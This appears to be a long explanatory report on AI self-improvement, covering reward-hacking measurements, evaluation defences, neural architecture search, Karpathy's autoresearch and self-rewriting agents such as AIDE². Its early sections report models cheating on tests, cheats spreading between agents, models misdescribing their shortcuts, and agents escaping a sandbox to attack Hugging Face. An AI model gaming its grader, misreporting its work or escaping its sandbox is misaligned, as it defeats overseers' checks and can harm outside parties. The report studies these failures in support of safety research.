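Reward hacking is different because the system gets its score without doing the task as intended. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It shows that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

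Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and the uncertainty is considerable. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size is far too small to explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Since all the leading developers train models with automatic rewards, the spread suggests that this kind of training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

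Low cheating rates in one set of tests don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models in a British government study had taken forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI, which ran the study, had not prompted any of them to cheat. It describes its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' actions may miss some cases.

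### Why optimisation widens the gap

Any imperfect score can be written as

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

When a developer picks the system with the highest score, part of its lead probably comes from a favourable error, whereas the error of a system picked at random is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, the best scorer out of 10 then has a score about 1.1 standard deviations of the error above its true quality. The excess is about 1.8 with 100 candidates and about 2.7 with 10,000. The true quality of the chosen system rises by the same amount, so the selection is still worthwhile, but the score overstates the improvement by more as the number of candidates grows.

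Cheating is worse, because a successful cheat gets full marks however bad the work is. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts at a task, a batch of 100 attempts has about a 55% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a batch of 500 has about a 98% chance. If the model cannot solve the task honestly, the cheat may be the only attempt that earns a reward. The group-based training described earlier gives the strongest reinforcement to a lone success among eight attempts. The risk is therefore greater on harder tasks, which a company needs to keep a strong model improving.

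The error can then pass to the next generation. Meta's CWM, for example, learned partly from attempts by an earlier version. If the filter misses faulty patches and cheats in such attempts, the successor learns them as good work and then produces the next batch of training data. Some evidence suggests that the damage can spread beyond the original tasks. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended.

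Cheating can spread between agents even without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheats could spread the same way in a research operation where thousands of agents build on each other's results.

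Errors need not accumulate, however. A better model may find faults that its predecessor missed, and OpenAI says that flaws in evaluations are already easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Reward hacking also fell during a run of AIDE², a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Whether errors grow or shrink depends largely on the checks between generations.

### How well do the defences work?

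The standard defence is held-out evaluation, which scores a system on tasks or data that it never sees while it is improving. If a gain disappears on the held-out tasks, the developers know that it was specific to the tasks they trained on. The evaluation has to be independent as well as secret. In the lower-case example, hidden text processed by the same faulty function would not reveal the bug.

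Using a held-out test to choose between models also makes its scores less reliable. If a company trains 100 models and releases the one with the best held-out score, the arithmetic above applies to that score too. The company needs fresh tasks to measure how good the released model is.

In Zero2Repo, the agent never sees the tests that decide its score. After it submits a program, the system copies the work into a fresh environment with no network access, then adds the tests and runs them there, so the agent can't edit them. Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues also planted defects in working programs and checked that the tests rejected the faulty versions. Even with these defences, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in the harness where it did better. That is much better evidence of ability than a pass on tests that the agent could see or change, though it doesn't show that a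 maintainer would want the code.

Keeping the grader out of reach also requires a sandbox that the agents cannot escape. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much an outside check helps an agent that makes honest mistakes. After each failed request, the agent got a message saying only that verification had failed, and one chance to repair its work. This raised the share of completed chains of requests from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests were no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But more than half of the mistakes remained after the repair attempt, and the share of chains in which agents broke working code rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. In a further test of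 two models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

The check does not have to be perfect. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points. For this purpose, an occasional false alarm does much less harm than a missed fault.

Asking another model to review the work was much less effective. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and on average they were right 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Even a correct rejection may not be enough where agents share their work. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when they could still see a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Removing the cheat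 from the shared record would probably be safer than leaving it there with a warning.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A real gain in test scores may not extend to work that the tests don't measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to make AI algorithms more efficient, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. A system good at optimisation finds a way to train models with less computing power. The same chips can then train a system even better at optimisation, which finds the next saving.

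Skill at running a hospital or negotiating a contract plays no part in that loop. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while the economy grows much as before. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while practical skills may depend on scarce data. They call their division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also include many parts of mathematics and coding, which have economic value, and could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

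Progress in a narrow area can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network. Suppose two necessary processes each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some processes also have a limit, since code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency.

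### Does practice on checkable tasks improve other work?

If training on tests also improved judgement, taste and planning, the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities would matter much less. The maintainers in METR's study assessed qualities that tests do not measure, and later models did better on them. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. But companies also train their models on human examples and ratings, so the study doesn't show that training on tests caused the improvement.

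In SWE-CC, models that fixed more issues did not always follow more of a project's rules. Dang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, in one of the two harnesses, fixed 86.6% of issues and complied with 55.3% of the applicable rules, while Kimi K2.5 fixed 76.2% and complied with 57.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first on both measures. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that a model can get better at fixing issues without an equal gain in following rules.

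The review results in BOBA-Bench are harder to reconcile with the idea that skills transfer easily between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84% of the individual requests in its chains, but it was among the models that accepted most of the wrong implementations they reviewed. Judging code seems closely related to writing it, so if practice at writing code has not produced reliable reviewers, there is little reason to assume that it will produce good judges of research directions.

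There is evidence that skills transfer between tasks that programs can check. The student model that Liang and colleagues trained on bug fixes also improved on command-line tasks, though the search agent that Zhai and colleagues trained made no net gain in mathematics. The research on cheating suggests that general habits can transfer too, and these might include useful ones, such as testing an assumption before relying on it.

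To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, using checkable tasks for only one, and have people judge both on work that no program can score, such as plans for new experiments. Without such a comparison, the evidence suggests some transfer to closely related tasks but gives little support for a general improvement in judgement.

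## What did neural architecture search achieve, and how good is the analogy?

Machines were designing machine-learning systems several years before language models could program. Neural architecture search automatically looks for a good neural network layout, guided by the scores of trained candidates, where the layout is the number of layers, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. Designing a layout by hand takes expertise and a lot of time, and it is close to the centre of what AI researchers do. If automated design tends to speed up its own progress, the history of this method is a reasonable place to look for signs of it.

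### A network that proposes networks

A short string of choices can describe a neural network's layout, so a second network can learn to write such strings. Zoph and Le built a search on this idea at Google in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They called the second network the controller. For image classifiers, the search repeats four steps.

1. The controller proposes a network, one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the size and number of the filters (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns in the image) and which earlier layers to take input from.
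2. A program builds the proposed network and trains it on 45,000 images.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward is the cube of that accuracy, which stretches the differences between good networks. Going from 95% to 96% adds about 2.7 points of reward.
4. The controller's weights move so that the choices behind good networks become more likely.

The direction of the move in step 4 is

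$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $m$ is the number of networks in the batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices that describe a network, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. The principle is the same as in GRPO, the usual algorithm for training coding agents, except that $b$ takes the place of the group's mean.

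Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network they found had an error rate of 3.65%. A comparable network designed by people had 3.74%, and a newer version of that human-designed network had 3.46%, so the search produced a design roughly as good as the experts' designs.

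Zoph and Le did some of the work themselves. They decided where the network should shrink the image, tuned the training settings after the search, and added 40 filters to every layer of the winning design. Adding the filters cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

The search did better on language. Language models at the time applied a small "cell" to one word after another, and the controller designed a new cell with a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 lower than the previous record. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) Once researchers found a better way to train the LSTM, an older cell designed by people, it beat the new cell with a perplexity of 57.3, according to *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019).

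### Cheaper searches

Two weeks on 800 GPUs is 11,200 GPU-days, nearly all of it used to train networks that the search then discarded. Researchers reduced this computation in two main ways.

One approach was to search for a small building block and repeat it. In 2017, Zoph, Le and two colleagues searched for good blocks on CIFAR-10, where training takes little computation. They then stacked copies of them into a much larger network, NASNet, for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. NASNet got 82.7% of ImageNet's test photographs right on its first guess, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation.

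The other was weight sharing. The search trains one large network that contains all the candidates, and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of being trained from scratch. Li and Talwalkar estimate that such a search takes about as much compute as fully training a single network. ENAS, a well-known example from 2018, took half a GPU-day for one search.

EfficientNet, which Google published in 2019, combined an automated search with a scaling rule that people had worked out. The search found a small base network, and the rule enlarged it by multiplying the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 at each step. Computation grows with depth, with the square of width and with the square of resolution, so each step multiplies it by $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$. The largest version reached 84.3% on ImageNet with 8.4 times fewer weights than the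 best earlier network. A good part of that gain came from the scaling rule rather than the search.

### How much did the searching matter?

To know how much a sophisticated search method contributes, one has to compare it with random search. Li and Talwalkar found that the field had hardly done this. The ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random network, and the paper on DARTS, a leading rival, had used 8 random networks on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

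Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS had used, and added early stopping. Their program trained many random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the process. On the language benchmark, it evaluated more than 300 networks in two GPU-days and reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published figures of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still did better than this version of random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had implied.

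They also combined random search with weight sharing, which scored 55.5 on the language benchmark, slightly better than DARTS. When they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the score worsened to 56.5. Changing the seeds therefore affected the score about as much as choosing between leading methods. Of 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at the main conferences since 2018, none supplied enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

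In Zoph and Le's own comparison, the controller clearly beat random search. Both findings can be right. Li and Talwalkar's random search could drop bad candidates early, which made it a much stronger baseline. Later researchers also searched among building blocks they already knew worked, so even a random pick was decent. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci tested this second explanation in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020). On five datasets, they compared eight search methods with the average random network from the same search space, trained in the same way. Many of the methods barely beat that average. Much of the success had come from the people who chose what to search over and how to train the result.

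Researchers made the biggest advance in network design of those years without architecture search. In 2017 a group at Google designed the Transformer, which relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh every earlier word when it processes the current one. Zoph and Le's controller could not have found it, because attention was not among the components it could choose from.

Once the Transformer existed, search could refine it. The Evolved Transformer (2019) started from the human design and matched the large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6% fewer weights. Primer (2021) searched over lower-level operations, and most of its gain came from two small changes, one of which was to square the output of a simple function inside each layer. At 500 million weights, Primer matched a standard Transformer with about a quarter of the training compute. Nanochat, a small project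 for training language models, still uses the squaring change.

### Searching over whole programs

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, reduced the menu to basic mathematical operations and started with empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from an example. The search copied a good program, changed an instruction at random, scored the result and repeated this a vast number of times. It found linear models, then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then several refinements that researchers had also found useful. On small image tasks, the best program slightly outperformed a two-layer network that people had designed.

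This is impressive because it shows that a machine can find learning algorithms starting from almost nothing. It was less useful as engineering, since it took a great deal of computing to arrive at the textbook methods of the 1980s.

Lion, from 2023, started from something good. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights, and Google's researchers began their search with AdamW, the usual choice. The result fits in three lines:

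$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Here $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the network in training, $g_t$ is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ pulls the weights gently towards zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients fade. Because Lion uses only the sign of $c_t$, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the pull towards zero. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. It gave solid gains on image models, though on language models it was similar to AdamW or somewhat better. The search produced a program with redundant steps, which the researchers simplified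 by hand to get this rule.

### Why it never took off by itself

Neural architecture search supports one part of the argument for recursive self-improvement. Machines can improve the designs of machine-learning systems when they have a score to optimize, sometimes beyond what experts had achieved, and people have adopted some of the resulting designs.

But a network that labels photographs cannot propose other networks, so finding a better one did not improve the search. In the notation of the first section, $X$ improved but the improver $I$ did not. The controller did get better during a search, but only through a learning rule that people had written.

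In one case, architecture search came close to improving itself. Zoph and Le's controller was an LSTM, and their search found a cell that beat the LSTM at modelling language. They could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and searched again, but instead they tried the cell in Google's translation system, where it raised the score slightly. Rebuilding the controller would probably have gained them very little. Nearly all the computation went into training candidates. Such a loop also depends on a better controller finding better architectures, and the later results on random search suggest that the difference would have been modest.

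### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, used a coding agent as the searcher. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a set-up with three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the whole training program, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions that a person writes in plain English.

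The agent edits the training program, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not seen. If the change lowers this number, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent undoes it. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The measure was nanochat's "time to GPT-2", the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. This fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *recursive self-improvement*. A second round, which Karpathy described on Hacker News, cut it to 1.65 hours.

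According to the *nanochat* leaderboard, two people cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in early March by switching to a different dataset. That one change saved 27%, while both rounds of autoresearch together saved 18%. The agent could not have made the change in the published set-up, because the data is handled in a file it may not edit. As with the earlier searches, a person's decision about what to search over limited the result.

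### Is this just tuning?

Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, the older family of automatic methods that includes neural architecture search. Karpathy replied that the old kind of search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning (2026)* accepts the critics' standard that agents would offer little beyond the classical tools if they only adjusted hyperparameters (numbers such as the step size or the number of layers) within a fixed design.

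Karpathy conceded on Hacker News that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something like hyperparameter tuning. In the second round he told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent then wrote new code for several changes to the network's design, and some of them helped. One lets the network mix a little of the previous word into its representation of the current one. No classical tuner could have made this change, since nobody had listed it as an option, but the agent did have a human project to draw from.

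Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, put the dispute to a test. They pulled 14 hyperparameters out of Karpathy's training program, set a range for each, and let classical methods tune them. Language models either tuned the same 14 numbers or edited the code freely. Every method had 24 hours of training time on a GPU, and they ran each one three times. A selection of the results:

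| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting program | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model | 14 numbers | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 numbers | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 numbers | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
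| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 numbers | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models did not beat the classical methods. That is a little harsh on Opus 4.6, which tied with TPE, since the gap between them was only about a tenth of the spread between runs. The models also had no tools and no access to the literature, the advantages that Karpathy had stressed, although it helped them that the clock stopped while they were thinking. They were poor at tuning a fixed list of numbers. The 27-billion-parameter model barely improved on the starting program and did worse than random guessing.

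The best method was Centaur, a hybrid in which a classical optimiser called CMA-ES runs the search. On 30% of the trials, a language model receives the optimiser's proposal and internal estimates and may substitute its own proposal. In one case the model replaced odd batch sizes with powers of two, which suit the hardware, and chose an attention pattern that saves memory. CMA-ES has no built-in information about either. But when the 27-billion-parameter model's share was raised to 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, far worse than the 0.9785 that CMA-ES achieved alone.

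The critics have a point about what autoresearch did in its first round, but Karpathy's point about what the method allows is stronger. An AI company should probably give the agent a classical tuner as one of its tools.

### Does a better model make a better searcher?

The older searches could not become a self-improvement loop because the networks they produced could not usefully run searches themselves, and the quality of the searcher made little difference anyway. Language-model agents remove the first obstacle, since a company that trains a better language model can use it to run the agent the same day. Whether a better searcher now makes more difference is an empirical question.

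The evidence from Ferreira and colleagues' experiments is mixed. Opus 4.6 was much better than the mid-sized Qwen model at editing code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was not. In the hybrid, a model with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a two-week trial in May in which two agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small model. They could change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. In about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they cut the number of steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% reduction took nearly as many trials as Zoph and Le's search.

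In a later trial with newer models and no internet access, Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the rest. No model invented a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. Even so, the trial shows a link that neural architecture search lacked, because a better product of AI research is also better at doing that research.

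Self-improvement is recursive only if what the agents find also helps to build the next agent. Autoresearch did not meet this condition because, as Kahn points out, the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, and a model at the level of GPT-2 cannot do the agent's job. Researchers have tried other ways to address this gap. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents rewrite their own harness, and *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on designing learning algorithms. Karpathy expects the leading companies to let swarms of agents tune small models and then apply the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, which he calls "just engineering".

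The route does have a precedent. Muon, an optimiser that people developed for the modded-nanogpt competition, was used to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. A later version, Kimi K2.7, was among the models that Prime Intellect set to work on the same kind of problem.

Changes that work in small experiments can also fail at larger scale. A Hacker News commenter objected that a five-minute run may favour a change that speeds up early training but holds the model back later. Karpathy's 20 improvements did carry over to a larger model, though that model was still small. Li and Talwalkar had seen rankings shift with training time alone. Two of their networks were almost level after 300 passes through the data, with perplexities of 63.8 and 63.9, but were a full point apart after 3,600 passes. The leading companies' training runs differ from a five-minute experiment far more than those two training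 lengths differ from each other.

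## What happens when a coding agent rewrites its own code?

Karpathy's agent rewrote a program that trains small models, but its own code, called the harness, stayed the same. A harness is an ordinary repository of the kind coding agents edit, so several groups have had agents edit their own harnesses. This is the most literal form of self-improvement that anyone can try without training a model.

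### Proof before change

The strictest design for a self-rewriting program is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with one part that works on whatever problem the machine faces and another that searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and utility function, which measures its expected performance over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof that running that program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

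Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further for a better rewrite. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, so the machine cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

Requiring a proof means the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof, and a real machine would run out of time on many others. Agents built on language models have a more basic problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a given model will react to a change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which sounds like an obvious improvement but may confuse an agent whose model or set-up it does not suit. Developers have to try the tool to find out whether it helps,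 so Schmidhuber's successors replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program they called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is code too, so it can work on itself:

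$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice problems. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. An improver evolved on one puzzle also outperformed the original on five other kinds of problem. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original.

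With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improver worse. The models' weights stayed fixed in every case and people chose the scoring, so Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement".

The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with a whole coding agent. It starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of variants by repeating these steps.

1. A program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some.
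2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The archive keeps the search from depending on the latest version. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scores that dropped, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single piece of text, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the benchmark, and the rules for keeping the archive and picking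 parents stayed fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Its gains tapered off quickly, so letting the improved agents do the editing apparently helped. But the researchers acknowledge that their design depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting itself.

Later work gives reason to doubt this. *Hyperagents* measured how much agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine could improve other agents in a new field and found about zero improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, note that a coding agent's own score can diverge from the scores of the agents it produces. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic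 Systems* (2026).

### AIDE²: a search inside a search

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI avoid part of this problem by testing agents on work closer to what self-improvement requires. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent, a program that, like autoresearch, repeatedly edits code to raise a measurable score.

In the inner loop, the research agent gets a task, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It proposes solutions, runs them and receives a public score for each. It continues until it has spent a fixed sum of money on the language model and on running the code, then submits one solution.

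In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system then runs the rewritten agent on every task, gives each submitted solution a private score using data the agent never sees, and averages the scores into a grade. If that grade beats the best so far, the outer loop edits the rewritten agent next.

Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't get a better grade just by spending more. The private score catches agents that have tuned their solutions too closely to the public one. This mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

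The tasks covered machine learning, hard optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues used AIDE-human as the outer agent's code. Weco's staff had developed this commercial research agent over two years. The inner agent started as a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent.

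In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human on the same tasks. Two repeat runs also produced improvements, but the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

Those counts are less impressive than they look. Suppose that all 99 proposals were useless and that the grades differed only through independent random errors. The first proposal would still have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting agent, the second a 1 in 3 chance of scoring best of the three, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add up these chances:

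$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The three runs of AIDE² accepted 4.3 rewrites on average. Real grades are messy, because some proposals crash and errors on shared tasks tend to be correlated. Still, a loop that made no real progress would also produce a series of accepted rewrites and a rising grade. Only tests that weren't used to select the rewrites can show whether the agent got better.

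### Better on tasks it had never met

Srikanth and colleagues ran four agents on four outside benchmarks: the starting agent, the best agent at step 47, the final agent from step 85, and AIDE-human. Higher scores are better, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) |
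|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, by margins that would rarely arise by chance, so the loop produced real improvements. The weather result is striking because nothing in the selection tasks resembled forecasting. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting program in every run, while the other two agents found comparable changes in at most one run out of three.

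The result against AIDE-human is more modest. The final agent clearly won on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was a weak opponent. On MLE-Bench the final agent leads by about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level. Matching two years of engineering in eight days is still impressive, though the engineers' own agent did the rewriting.

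Most of the gain had also arrived by step 47. The later rewrites helped on ALE-Bench and made no measurable difference elsewhere.

The changes are sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, based on how well each is doing. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. It also no longer pastes the full history of its work into each prompt, which allows more attempts under a fixed budget. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's by the end of a run.

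One rule in the new code, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Another addition repaired a private scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues find it encouraging that the agent repaired the script instead of exploiting it. But the repair also shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading, which may explain some of the rise in the grade.

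Reward hacking also fell, although the grade didn't measure it. In the test, agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's arithmetic. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speedup when a real training program used it. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, against 39% for AIDE-human. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over AIDE-human is about three cases. The fall from 55% to 32% is larger, at about nine cases, but nobody knows which rewrites caused it.

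### The ignition test

The evidence so far is that AIDE² produced a better research agent. Recursion would also require the improved agent to do the rewriting. In all 99 rounds of the main run, AIDE-human did the rewriting, and it did not change during the run.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call the ignition test to find out whether an improved agent is better at improving agents than its predecessor was. Each of the six runs lasted 50 steps and started with the agent from step 47 as the one to improve. In three runs that agent also did the rewriting, and in the other three AIDE-human did.

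The runs with the evolved agent in charge ended at an average of 0.780, and those with AIDE-human at 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to get near its final level sooner, after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but with three runs on each side that could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, but note that the evolved agent was not obviously worse at the job, which is a modest point in its favor because nobody had designed it for that role.

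A tie might also mean that the test could not measure a difference between the two. The main run had ended at 0.778, so all the runs finished close to 0.78. If a harness using Gemini 3 Flash can't score much higher than that on these tasks, even a better improver could have raised the score only slightly.

The small experiment matters so much because the main run's seven improvements in a row don't by themselves show that the improver got better. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, any improver would gain 0.1 from an agent in state A and 0.8 from an agent in state B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times better, even though both are equally good and B was just easier to improve.

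It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from shrinking gains that the improver isn't getting better. Gains can shrink even as the improver gets better, because the system it works on has less room left to improve. In an ordinary run, the improver and its starting point change together, so more rounds won't show which of them caused a change in the gains. The ignition test avoids both mistakes by starting every run from the same agent.

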